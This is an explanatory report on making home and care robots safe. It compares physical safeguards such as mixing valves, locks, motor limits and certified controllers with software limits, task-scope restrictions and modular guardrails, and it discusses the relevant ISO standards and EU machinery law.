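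A thermostatic mixing valve avoids this problem by blending hot and cold water to a preset temperature on the way to the tap. A heat-sensitive element in the valve expands as the water gets hotter and narrows the hot inlet. If the cold supply fails, the valve shuts off the hot water. With the valve set to 45 °C, the robot can open the hot tap fully and the bath will not scald anyone quickly.

Strictly speaking, the valve is an active measure, because the element has to move. But it uses no camera, software or electricity, so whatever leads the robot to misjudge the bath is very unlikely to make the valve fail too. Software layers that rely on the same camera images are not independent in this way.

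In a randomised trial, a Glasgow housing association fitted valves set to 45 °C for families with young children. A year later, the median temperature at the bath tap was 46 °C in those homes and 55 °C in the others. But families with a valve were less likely to check the temperature of every bath, and about a third of them said the water was not hot enough. A robot that hears the same complaint might add hot water from a kettle, which the valve cannot prevent.

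New Zealand allows water of up to 50 °C at new bathroom taps in houses, but only 45 °C in schools, hospitals and care homes. At 50 °C, a robot has less than a minute to detect that it has put a child in water that is too hot. Human carers make this kind of mistake too. *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* (Prokopenko, Reed and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 patients with tap-water scalds at a British burns unit, one of whom was burned when carers hoisted the patient into a hot bath. Limiting the temperature does not prevent drowning, so someone still has to watch a bather who cannot sit up unaided.

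### Hobs, medicines and cleaning products

A hob can also limit how hot the pan gets and still do most cooking. Frying needs oil at about 180 °C, and common cooking oils ignite without a flame or spark somewhere above 350 °C. A hob that senses the pan's temperature and cuts its power between these two points can fry food without setting the oil alight. It can still burn a hand, because frying temperatures are far above those that injure skin.

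An induction hob heats the metal of the pan directly and has no flame or glowing element, so a robot that leaves a tea towel on an empty one is unlikely to start a fire. But the hob could heat a steel aerosol can if its base is wide enough to register as a pan. Switching to induction therefore does not fully solve the problem of language models that put cans of compressed air on a burner.

Households can lock up medicines and dangerous chemicals, but a dexterous robot could open an ordinary childproof catch, which relies on a child's lack of strength or skill. The lock needs a key that the robot cannot get, or a code that nobody gives the robot. An electronic lock also needs to be separate from any home network the robot can control.

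A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time is often better than a locked cupboard, because it reduces the amount of medicine within the robot's reach while still letting the robot take tablets to residents. The robot might still give a dose to the wrong person, but the most it can give by mistake is one dose.

Keeping bleach in one room and ammonia or acidic descaler in another prevents a leak from mixing them and makes the robot less likely to pick up both for the same job. But a robot that can walk between rooms can still bring them together. Locking one of them away is safer, and most households can clean well without bleach.

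### Can people be expected to change their homes?

Homes last for decades, and most of the ones that robots will enter already exist. Safety rules for buildings tend to apply only to new work. The British limit of 48 °C at the bath covers new homes, and New Zealand's rule exempts existing taps. Prokopenko and colleagues cite evidence from New York City that, after a similar rule took effect, all the tap-water scalds happened in older, exempt homes. This is encouraging, but most homes in the city were exempt, so most scalds would have happened in them even if the rule had no effect.

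Some of the most useful changes do not require rebuilding the home. According to WaterSafe's *Thermostatic Valves Can Prevent Devastating Scalding Accidents*, a plumber can put a mixing valve in the existing pipework near a bath or basin. Installation cost a large landlord about £14 per home in the Glasgow trial, but a household that calls out a plumber for one valve should expect to pay many times as much. *Preventing childhood scalds within the home* reports that fitting valves when landlords refurbish bathrooms, together with safety education, saved £1.41 for every £1 spent. These savings come from preventing scalds that happen without any robot, so the valve may be worth having even if the robot never runs a bath.

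Other changes cost little to install but are a nuisance every day. Someone with arthritis may struggle with a locked medicine cupboard, and a hob that cuts out during a long simmer will annoy anyone who cooks. People prop open doors and leave keys in locks for the same reasons that workers climb over fences. Changes that need no effort once installed, such as a mixing valve, are therefore likely to last longer than those that require a resident to lock something every time. A robot could remind people to lock the cupboard, but the protection would then depend partly on the robot again.

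A more basic objection from robot makers is that redesigning the home undermines the main argument for a humanoid, which is that it can use stairs, handles and tools made for people. A family that has to rebuild its home around the robot might do better to buy several simpler machines. This objection is strong against fences, overhead rails and two-metre clearances, which would turn a kitchen into a factory cell. It is much weaker against a mixing valve or a dose dispenser, because people can still use the room as they did before. Parents of toddlers already make similar small changes, such as fitting stair gates and moving the bleach.

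A robot that visits many homes is harder to make safe in this way. A care company could fit valves in its regular clients' bathrooms, but it could not assume that a hotel or a relative's house had them. In an unfamiliar bathroom, the robot would have to measure the water temperature itself before anyone got in, so the bather's safety would again depend on its sensors and software.

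## Restricting which tasks the robot can do

A care company could deal with unfamiliar bathrooms by forbidding its robots to run a bath anywhere the company has not fitted a valve. This would narrow the robots' task scope, the set of permitted jobs, objects, places and users. A narrow scope can keep a robot away from hazards that nobody can remove from its body or the building, such as a sharp knife. But the robot can usually still physically do the forbidden job, so most such limits hold only while software or a person enforces them.

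### Limits for a machine that can do anything

ISO 12100 requires the designer to start by defining the limits of the machine. These include its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the designer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a bread slicer is intended for slicing loaves, but a user might foreseeably push the last piece through with their fingers. Writing down that misuse makes it obvious that the slicer needs a guard.

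The method depends on knowing what the machine is for. In a press release about new software for its home humanoid NEO, 1X says the robot can turn "any prompt into new actions". Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, calls this a first step towards a robot that can master "nearly anything you could think to ask". Nobody can list the hazards of an intended use that the customer will choose after buying the robot. Foreseeable misuse is also open-ended, because a company that advertises a robot for almost any request can hardly claim later that it did not foresee a particular one.

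The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, deals with this by requiring separate assessments of the robot and its job. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the first part does not treat the robot as a complete machine. The second part covers the finished application, which an integrator designs by combining the robot with tools and safeguards for a particular job. It covers only hazards from the intended use and from misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025). An arm that moves from packing boxes to polishing metal therefore needs a new assessment, even if the arm itself is unchanged. Zanella and colleagues see this as correcting the belief that a collaborative robot's design makes it safe for any task.

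A factory robot is limited to certain tasks largely because its workspace lacks the objects and materials that other tasks would need. In the cell that Siemens engineers built for a humanoid, for example, the integrator decides what comes in on the conveyor. The humanoid could probably pour bleach into a bucket of ammonia, but a factory has no reason to send it either chemical.

Suppliers of industrial robots also use contracts to make customers responsible for some of the safety work. Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* require customers to test and monitor robots that run its software and to ensure that the robots operate safely. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), Spot, a four-legged robot, is "not intended for in-home use or use near children", except as its documentation provides. Terms like these have some effect because a business can train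 its staff and keep children off its premises.

ISO 10218 does not cover robots used in homes, to lift people, or to handle dangerous loads such as acids. A household also has no integrator, so either the robot's maker does that job for thousands of homes it has never seen, or the family does it without knowing how.

### Lists of permitted skills

A maker can give its robot a fixed list of skills, such as wiping a table or loading a washing machine, and have it refuse everything else. This works best when a planner builds each job from separate programs, because the planner can't call a program for lighting a candle if nobody has written one.

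A vision-language-action model uses one network to produce all the movements, so designers cannot remove a task by leaving out its program. Chen and colleagues found that training the network only on permitted jobs does not confine it to them either. A list of permitted skills for such a robot has to work by checking each instruction, so it has the same weaknesses as any other instruction filter.

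The maker must also decide how broad each skill should be. A "pour" skill covers tea, bleach and petrol. "Pour cold water from the jug into a glass" is much safer, but a household would need hundreds of skills that narrow. Even a safe skill can be dangerous at the wrong moment. Sinha and colleagues warn that a mismatch between a planner and the controller below it can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, engineers might develop a wiping skill on cold tables, and the planner might then use it on a hot hob.

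### NEO and hot, heavy or sharp objects

NEO's best-known limits concern the objects it can handle. Around the time 1X opened orders in October 2025, Børnich said the robot could not pick up things that were too heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. It is unclear whether all three limits still apply in late 2026. The company has since finished a new hand with 25 joints, described in Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. A hand that dexterous can almost certainly hold a knife, so a ban on sharp things would have to come from software, training or company policy.

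The strength of NEO's motors limits how much weight it can handle. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists an arm payload of 18 pounds (about 8 kg) and a carrying limit of 55 pounds (25 kg). But an 8 kg object that falls one metre lands with almost 80 joules of energy, about nine times as much as a 1 kg jar falling from a worktop. A weight limit based on motor strength therefore excludes few of the loads that could injure someone.

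The other two exclusions depend on recognising the object. A camera can identify most knives on a table but may miss one under a plate or in soapy water, and an ordinary camera cannot tell a hot pan from a cold one. A temperature sensor in the fingertips would detect a hot pan on contact, but not hot coffee in a mug with a cool handle.

Permitted tasks can also involve excluded objects. Merritt (2026) lists unloading the dishwasher among the simple tasks NEO can do, yet a dishwasher often contains sharp knives, and its plates are hot just after a cycle. The family could take out the knives first and let the plates cool, but this is a procedural measure, and people will sometimes forget.

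The exclusions have to apply to remote operators as well as to the robot's software. For chores NEO does not know, 1X offers an Expert Mode in which a staff member guides the robot remotely, and Road to VR mentions a configurable list of harder tasks for these operators. 1X says that NEO otherwise works autonomously. However, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article from October, reports that the robot on sale still works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset. An operator can probably judge what is likely to be hot better than the robot's software can, but can also ignore a rule when a customer is waiting.

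Robot vacuums have had similar lists for years. The *safety information* in a manual on ManualsLib lists glass, nails, hot ashes, bleach and ammonia among the things owners should not let the vacuum pick up. Only the owner enforces this, by clearing the floor. If the owner forgets, the vacuum may catch fire or give off fumes, but it can only take in what fits under it. A humanoid that doesn't follow the same list can open the cupboard where the bleach is and carry the bottle to another room.

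### Rooms, users, hours and roles

A maker can restrict where a robot works by marking rooms on its map. This restriction fails if the robot misjudges its position, so a locked door is more reliable. The restriction also controls only where the robot goes, so a robot that stays out of the nursery can still meet a toddler in the hall.

A robot can check who is giving it instructions by recognising a face or asking for a code. This can stop a six-year-old from ordering it to fry chips, but it doesn't stop the robot from carrying out a parent's careless request. Remote control makes the check harder. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset, so a stolen phone might let a stranger control the robot inside the house unless the app identifies the person using it.

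Time limits are easy to enforce. A family could let the robot cook only during school hours, though this would not protect a child who is home ill. Permission can also run out in the middle of a job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial teams must define approved exit states for when someone withdraws a robot's authorisation. If a home robot's time runs out while it is carrying a pan of soup, it should put the pan down before it stops, so it needs permission to work slightly past the limit.

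A role combines several of these limits. In *AGI Robotics Safety and Alignment Framework*, Garikapti proposes checking each command against the robot's intended operating conditions, assigned role, body and surroundings, and the user's level of authority. The same robot could then work as a warehouse mover on one site and a caregiver on another, with different permissions in each role.

Roles suit companies that move robots between sites, but all the checks depend on correct descriptions. If a technician sends a robot to a care home with the warehouse role still loaded, the software may approve lifts far too fast for a bedroom. A radio tag in the wall of each building could make that mistake less likely by selecting the role automatically.

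### Combinations of safe skills

A robot with 50 skills has 1,225 possible pairs of skills and 19,600 possible groups of three, ignoring order. For *n* skills, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. Testing each skill by itself covers none of these combinations. At ten minutes per test, testing every group of three once would take about 136 days nonstop, and testing each group in every order would take six times as long.

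| Number of skills or objects | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

Counting skills understates the problem because the danger often comes from combining objects, and even a small flat contains more than 200 of them. Mixing bleach with ammonia takes only one skill, pouring, used twice with different bottles. The two steps can also be hours apart. A robot might leave bleach in a bucket in the morning and receive a harmless-looking request to fill the same bucket with an ammonia cleaner in the afternoon. A filter that judges each request separately would probably approve both steps.

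Most combinations of skills are harmless, so a maker doesn't need to test them all. Chemical plants use compatibility charts, which sort chemicals into groups such as acids and oxidisers and show which groups must not be mixed. A robot maker could similarly sort skills by what they leave behind, such as heat, spilled liquid or an open container. Eight groups would give only 36 pairs to examine, including pairs within the same group. The chart would still miss any hazard that didn't fit one of its groups.

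The maker can also require the robot to finish every job by restoring the room to a known state, with lids on, the hob off and buckets empty. Fewer hazards then carry over from one job to the next, but the robot has to remember any that do. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that has loosened a container's lid and should no longer grip the container in certain places. If a resident loosened the lid instead, the robot would have no memory of it.

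Removing an item from the list is more effective than either method. Dropping one skill out of 50 removes 49 pairs and 1,176 triples, and keeping no ammonia in the house removes every combination involving it, including the ones nobody has thought of. Kletz made much the same argument for keeping less cyclohexane at a chemical works. Conversely, adding a 51st skill creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples, even if the skill looks safe on its own.

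### One general robot or several narrow machines

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to Merritt. When 1X launched it, DroneXL (2025) contrasted it with a new robot vacuum that worked without human help and cost a fraction of the price. The blog post *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) makes a similar comparison with the author's Roomba, which does one job reasonably well for a reasonable price.

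Narrow machines also have a safety advantage, because each needs only the heat, speed or force for its own job, and its maker can enclose the dangerous part. A dishwasher sprays very hot water behind a latched door, and a washing machine locks its door while the drum spins. Neither machine can carry its hazard into another room or combine it with another machine's.

The work these machines leave undone is mostly carrying things between them, folding and tidying, such as bringing the laundry down, loading it and putting it away. These jobs are tedious, but they need little force and no heat. A household could therefore leave the hot, sharp and fast work to enclosed machines and buy a fairly weak robot to load and unload them. This robot would need to do a much narrower range of tasks than one that cooks and cleans by hand, but the household would have to own the other machines and find room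 for them.

The usefulness a household loses by limiting its robot to fewer jobs depends on which jobs it drops. Suppose the most useful job saves three hours a week, the second saves half as much, the third saves a third as much, and so on. The *k*th job then saves 3/*k* hours but adds *k* − 1 new pairs of jobs. If the household would give up seven seconds a week to avoid the risk from each pair, it should stop at 39 jobs. If it would give up 70 seconds, it should stop at 12. The robot with 12 jobs saves 9.3 hours a week, and the one with 39 saves 12.8. These numbers are invented, but wherever a few common chores take up most of the time, a cautious household could rule out most jobs and keep most of the benefit.

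Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, is sceptical about such limits. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid. Homes contain children, visitors, pets and clutter, and a robot confined to a setting more like a factory cell would be less useful.

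This is a good argument against restricting people and rooms, since a family cannot keep its own members out of the way whenever the robot works. It is a weaker argument against restricting tasks. A robot that only moves laundry and dishes still has to cope with clutter and toddlers, but it isn't holding a knife or a pan of hot oil while it does.

### Widening the scope in stages

A maker could first release a robot with a few low-hazard skills, then add others by software update as it gathers evidence from homes. This is an attractive compromise because some failures will appear only when robots work among real families, and the early ones will happen during low-hazard tasks such as carrying towels.

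Showing that a single skill is safe takes a lot of evidence, but it is feasible. If a robot completes *N* runs without injuring anyone, the true injury rate per run is below 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each use the skill once a day would complete these in a month. Runs with remote operators would not count, because they test the operator's judgment as well as the robot's. A substantial change to the software would weaken the evidence from earlier versions.

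The same method does not work for combinations, because testing all 19,600 triples to this standard would take 588 million runs. The 1,000 robots, each doing 20 jobs a day, would need about 80 years even if every job tested a different triple. A safe record with individual skills is therefore a reason to permit those skills, but it is not a substitute for removing the most dangerous ones from the list.

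Sinha and colleagues recommend evaluating robots continuously, as companies do with self-driving cars, and weighting failures by their severity. Without that weighting, a robot could be allowed to carry boiling water because it rarely fails at carrying cushions.

The main objection to staged widening is that companies have commercial reasons to allow more tasks before the evidence supports it. NEO's schedule partly supports this worry. In heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*, a report on an earlier unveiling, Børnich expected deliveries between 2027 and 2030, once the robot could move around a home safely and had learned enough to be useful. By October 2025, 1X was taking orders for delivery in 2026, and DroneXL reported that every chore still needed a remote operator. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) thought in July that NEO's hands were impressive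 but that it still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

1X could reasonably call remote operation a cautious first stage, since a person stays in control while the robot learns. But it also lets the company sell the robot before showing that it works autonomously. 1X tells buyers that NEO "learns and unlocks new capabilities" with use, so they will expect it to take on more tasks whether or not the evidence supports that.

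A company could resist this pressure more easily by publishing what evidence it requires for each new skill before collecting any, and by letting an outside body decide whether the skill has passed. Chemical companies have a similar practice called management of change, in which engineers review a modification before anyone makes it. The robot company would also have to be willing to withdraw a skill after an accident, which is hard when customers have paid for it.

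### Intended use in European law and draft standards

According to AIPlusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027 and creates a high-risk category for machinery with AI-enabled safety functions. Manufacturers will still have to consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The regulation also extends the risk assessment to behaviour that a machine is meant to develop after it is sold. A company that sells a robot by promising that it will learn new chores would therefore have to assess the risks it can foresee in those chores.

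The high-risk category may give makers a reason to prefer simpler limits. If a maker relies on a trained network to recognise knives and keep the robot's hand away from them, the network would probably count as an AI-enabled safety function, while a mechanical lock on the knife drawer would not. However, the regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover, and lawyers may disagree about whether a home humanoid is one of them.

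The most relevant international standard is ISO 13482. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots used as intended or in conditions the maker can reasonably foresee. ISO is replacing it with a standard for service robots in general. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for voting applies to robots with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. It has clauses on autonomous decisions, limits to the robot's operating space and protection against unauthorised use. For autonomous decisions, it follows the three steps of ISO 12100.

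The 2024 draft does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. 1X lists the maximum running speed of NEO, one of the best-known home humanoids, as 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. NEO could therefore fall outside the standard unless 1X limits its speed or the final text differs. The final draft was registered for formal approval in July 2025, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in mid-2026.

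Household robots may also get their own standard, IEC 63682. The British standards body, BSI, published a draft for comment in January 2026, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*, subtitled "Safety – Particular requirements". The International Electrotechnical Commission uses the phrase "particular requirements" for standards on single types of appliance, such as battery chargers. This works well for a charger, whose purpose is well known, but a general-purpose robot has no single use on which to base the requirements.

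Lee's main complaint about the revision of ISO 13482 is that it describes hazards without setting enforceable limits on them. He told IEEE Spectrum that it covers hazard identification, risk assessment and intended use, but has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots influence each other. He also objects that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, have no systematic place in the groups that write the standard, even though someone has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal. These groups also have limited research to draw on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on standards.

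The 2024 draft does have a clause on verifying and validating autonomous decisions, so Lee's criticism is about how much such a clause can require. A committee could write a test for whether a robot refuses to pick up a knife, but it would be much harder to write one for how people change their behaviour around a robot they have come to trust. A family that has watched a robot carry laundry safely for a year may start handing it the baby, and this misuse is foreseeable even if the manual forbids it.

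## Physical limits compared with software limits

The limits on a robot differ mainly in what would make them fail. A family can ignore a rule in the manual, but no instruction can make a small motor push harder than it physically can. Most limits fall between these two.

### What it takes to lose a limit

Hendershot, in the chemical engineers' magazine CEP (2012), says an inherent safety measure reduces a hazard in a way so basic to the design that it "cannot be changed or defeated without changing the process". A robot's equivalent of the process is its body, meaning its motors, gears, links and power supply. A measure is therefore not inherent if the hazard can return while these parts stay the same.

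The table compares five robots that might all keep their hands below 0.25 metres per second and look equally safe in a showroom. It shows the different ways they could lose that speed limit or, for padding, the protection the padding gives in a collision.

| What provides the protection | What it takes to lose it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A small motor or a light arm | Someone fits different parts | Inherent |
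| Padding | It wears out, someone takes it off, or the robot picks up something hard | Passive |
| A certified safety controller | Its electronics fail, or someone with access changes the setting | Active |
| Ordinary control software | A bug, an update or a changed setting | Active, with no established failure rate |
| A rule the model learned in training | An unfamiliar object or an oddly worded request | Active, with no established failure rate |

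*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, says that people who measure how hard a robot hits must switch off any speed or force limit that is not a designated safety function, or else assume the worst the robot can do. Limits set in ordinary software therefore do not count. A rule that a model learned in training would presumably be treated the same way.

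Designers can build a speed limit into an electric motor. As a motor turns, it generates a voltage that opposes the supply and rises with speed, so the motor stops accelerating once the two voltages are nearly equal. The supply voltage and the gears therefore fix the arm's top speed, and anyone who wants a faster arm has to change one of them. However, designers have to leave a margin, because a controller can push many brushless motors somewhat past this limit by weakening their magnetic field.

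### Active controls sold as safe design

The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard contains a test much like Hendershot's. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a robot belongs in Class I only if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its top speed is 250 mm per second or less, and it can push with no more than 50 newtons. The manufacturer has to meet all three limits without relying on any safety function. Fifty newtons is less than the force at which pain began anywhere on the body in the Mainz study. Because so little depends on the electronics, the standard allows much less reliable safety functions in Class I than in Class II, which covers all other robots.

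Few useful household robots would qualify for Class I. An arm limited to 50 newtons of force can lift roughly 5 kg at most. On a mobile robot, the 10 kg limit also includes the base, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II. The light ARMADA arm meets the mass limit but can move at about 25 times the allowed speed. The classification also leaves out the gripper and whatever it holds, so a Class I arm could still cut someone with a kitchen knife.

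1X says that the core platform of its home humanoid NEO is safe by design, according to The Robot Report. This is true of parts of NEO. Its low weight and light tendon-driven arms are inherent safety measures, and the soft polymer body and covered joints that 1X advertises are passive ones. But the repair website iFixit lists a top speed of 8 metres per second for the hands. Even if a hand had an effective mass of only 1 kg, the contact limit for an adult's chest would be 1.79 metres per second. NEO must therefore rely on its control system to keep its hands slow near people.

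The specifications also list a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash tests, where regulators have used limits of 700 to 1,000. The score rises steeply with speed, so this low result is reassuring only if the hand in the test was moving at close to 8 metres per second.

The same is true of most industrial robots that work beside people. DGUV classifies torque sensors, force sensors and speed limits as active measures. It notes that users can normally adjust the safety limits, except on miniature robots with an inherently safe design. It also warns against inferring anything about safety from the term "lightweight robot". ISO 12100 allows manufacturers to call some of these controls inherently safe, but a buyer who takes the phrase in Hendershot's sense will think the robot is safer than it is.

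### How often a certified limit fails

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related machine controls, assigns each safety function a performance level from a to e. A safety function includes everything from the sensor through the logic to the part that stops the motor. IFA (2017), a guide from the German institute for occupational safety, lists the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour for each level.

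Designers choose the level based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury could be permanent and people are often exposed, the required level is d when they can probably avoid it and e when they can't. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the industrial standard's default is level d for a protective stop or a reduced speed, and c for an emergency stop. That standard does not cover homes, but the same criteria would indicate level e for a robot that shares a room all day with a frail resident who cannot get out of a chair quickly.

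A common way to reach level d is to duplicate the electronics. Suppose one channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which is on the border between levels a and b. The designer adds a second channel, and the robot compares the two every hour and stops if they disagree. Independent faults would disable both channels between checks only about once in 10 billion hours. But overheating or a short circuit can disable both at once. If 2% of faults do this, the function fails about once in 5 million hours, almost always from a shared cause, and this rate is within level d.

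A failure rate that seems negligible for one robot can mean many failures across a large fleet. If *N* robots each run *H* hours a year and a function fails dangerously with probability *p* per hour, the fleet has about *NHp* such failures a year. The table assumes 100,000 robots each running 2,000 hours a year, or 200 million hours in total.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures a year in the fleet |
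|---|---|---|
| b | 3 to 10 | 600 to 2,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 200 to 600 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 20 to 200 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 2 to 20 |

A dangerous failure means only that the limit would not work when needed. It leads to injury only if the robot then tries to move too fast, a person is in the way and cannot avoid the robot, and the blow is hard enough.

Suppose the safety controller's speed limit fails on 100 robots in a year, and each runs for another 1,000 hours before an inspection finds the fault. If the ordinary software commands an excessive speed once in 1,000 hours, the fleet makes about 100 fast movements. If someone is within reach for a tenth of them, and half of those people can't move away in time, the robots hit about five people. The result is much worse if the ordinary software constantly commands full speed and relies on the safety controller to reduce it, because all 100 robots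 would then move too fast within minutes of the failure. The ordinary software should therefore keep speeds low enough that the robot rarely reaches its certified limit.

The table covers random hardware failures. Design errors are a separate problem, and IFA attributes a large proportion of them to software. The standard sets rules for preventing such errors but does not count them in the hourly figure. These errors matter more in a fleet because every robot with the same software has the same bugs.

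### How limits erode

A robot that meets its limits on delivery may not meet them three years later. DGUV says that worn joints and brakes, crashes, repairs, new programs and new parts can change how hard a robot presses or hits, and it recommends yearly inspections. The industrial standard also requires the manufacturer to say which tests are necessary after someone changes a part or adds equipment, but few families will test their robot's grip force after a repair.

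People can weaken physical limits too. If a repairer replaces a gripper motor with one twice as strong, a hand that could squeeze with 60 newtons can squeeze with 120. An owner may take off the padding to wash it and not put it back. But these changes happen to one robot at a time and usually require tools. Strengthening the motors of 100,000 robots would take 100,000 repairs, while a single update could raise a software speed limit in all of them overnight. Anyone who gains control of a robot's software can also remove any limits that only the software enforces.

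Designers can help protect software limits by keeping them in a separate safety controller that ordinary updates cannot alter. For industrial robots, DGUV says that anyone changing the safety limits must also use an enabling switch, a device that lets the robot move only while a person holds it in position. A household robot could require someone to press a button inside its body before it accepts a higher limit. This would also stop the manufacturer from raising the limit remotely, which some companies would dislike.

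The EU's new Machinery Regulation will cover some of this from January 2027. It defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates or increases a risk, according to the components company item. After such a change, the operator takes on all the manufacturer's obligations, according to the safety company Pilz. That makes sense for a factory with its own engineers. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design in "protection against corruption", which makes security part of machine safety (Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*).

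The rules for AI-based safety functions are less settled. In May 2026 the EU took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. A robot maker that relies on a trained network to keep people safe might then face weaker checks than one that uses a certified controller, even though the network is harder to verify.

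### The case for hardware

Sinha and colleagues raise the open question of whether robot makers can shift safety from software into hardware, because people can bypass a model's safeguards with clever prompts or by compromising its software. Most of their examples concern the robot's information: sensors that prove their data is genuine, sensors that record less private detail, and circuits that detect tampering. These would make it harder to deceive a robot about its surroundings, but a robot can still misjudge authentic camera images and swing its arm at full strength.

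The older argument for hardware limits, about force and speed, is the stronger one, because a motor's physical limits hold whatever the model outputs. A technician can also measure how hard the motor pushes with a force gauge, which takes a few minutes and requires no understanding of the neural network.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that hardware determines what information the software receives. A robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it, however good its model is. Better sensors would therefore help, but only through the software that interprets their readings.

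### The case for modular guardrails

The opposing view is that physical limits miss too much. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a filter on movements cannot judge context, and that a language model can but may react too slowly to prevent a collision. They also doubt that training alone is enough, because when a well-trained model makes a mistake, nothing checks its commands before they reach the motors.

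They propose separate modules outside the model. A monitoring layer assesses the robot's perception, plans and commands. A decision gate can then reject a plan or ask the user what they meant, and an action gate can alter each movement just before it reaches the motors. Engineers could test and replace each module without retraining the rest. The paper argues for an architecture but reports no experiments. LEASH, which Zhu and colleagues published nine months later, has a similar structure and greatly reduced harmful behaviour in simulation.

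Their best example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A crude rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. With both gates, the robot slows down, keeps 1.0 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision, and puts the pan down farther away. Limits built into the motors or gears can't restrict only hot pans, because the arm needs the same strength to carry a cold one.

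Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that guardrails built from AI models may fail at the same time as the model they check, since both may have learned from similar data. Overheating can similarly disable both safety channels in a pair. Large models also take time to judge a plan, so the action gate may have to slow the robot while it waits.

In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) makes a related case for a "virtual cage" that changes shape as people and robots move. He wants a predictable safety program beneath the AI, and several cheap sensors of different kinds in place of expensive certified ones. His company, 3Laws, works on robot safety, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. If two sensors each miss one person in 100 and fail independently, they both miss one in 10,000. But if 5% of each sensor's misses come from something that affects both, such as steam, they both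 miss about one in 1,700. Mixing kinds of sensor is therefore more valuable than adding more of the same kind.

### Weighing the two

Hardware limits stay the same whether a robot is in an empty kitchen or beside a toddler. Software can adjust to the situation, but it fails more often, and nobody yet knows how often. The best model with LEASH caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, which is still compatible with a harm rate as high as about one run in 92. A speed limit at level d fails less than once in a million hours. The two figures measure different things, and Zhu and colleagues chose tasks likely to cause mistakes, but the evidence for the speed limit is much stronger.

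To show by testing alone that a guardrail fails less than once in a million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take a year and a half to reach that total, and few companies would leave a model unchanged for that long.

Designers can combine physical and software limits in the same machine. IFA describes a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. Its designers can't reduce the force of the clamp or the energy of the blade, because the machine would no longer cut, so those hazards need safety functions at level e. When the blade is at rest, a mechanical link keeps it behind the clamp, so the resting blade needs no safety function. For each hazard, it is useful to ask whether a physical limit can deal with it, so that fewer hazards depend on software.

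### Carrying hot soup to a resident

Suppose a care-home robot must carry a portion of soup 10 metres from the kitchen to a resident in an armchair. The designer can start by making the soup less hot. Water at 70 °C gives an adult a second-degree burn in half a second, but at 55 °C it takes 15 seconds. The kitchen should keep the pot above about 60 °C to stop bacteria from growing, so only the portion should cool. A heat-sensitive latch, working like the element in a mixing valve, could hold the bowl in the kitchen until the soup is cool enough. A resident who likes very hot soup will complain. Thick soup also clings to skin and may burn faster than water at the same temperature.

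The robot can carry one 250-millilitre portion in a lidded bowl, on a tray mounted low on a broad wheeled base. The lid and the tray's raised edge are passive protection. Wheels also avoid the problem of legged robots falling during an emergency stop.

The right speed depends on the load, so the designer needs more than hardware limits. The base might need to travel at 1 metre per second for other jobs, so its motors and gears set that as the absolute limit. If it stopped from that speed in 0.3 seconds, soup in an open bowl with a radius of 8 cm would rise about 2.7 cm at the front. If it stopped in the same time from 0.3 metres per second, the soup would rise only 0.8 cm. A certified controller could therefore impose the lower speed whenever a switch under the tray detects weight. The journey would then take 33 seconds instead of 10. The switch would also slow the robot when it carries a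 pile of books, but the only harm would be a slower delivery.

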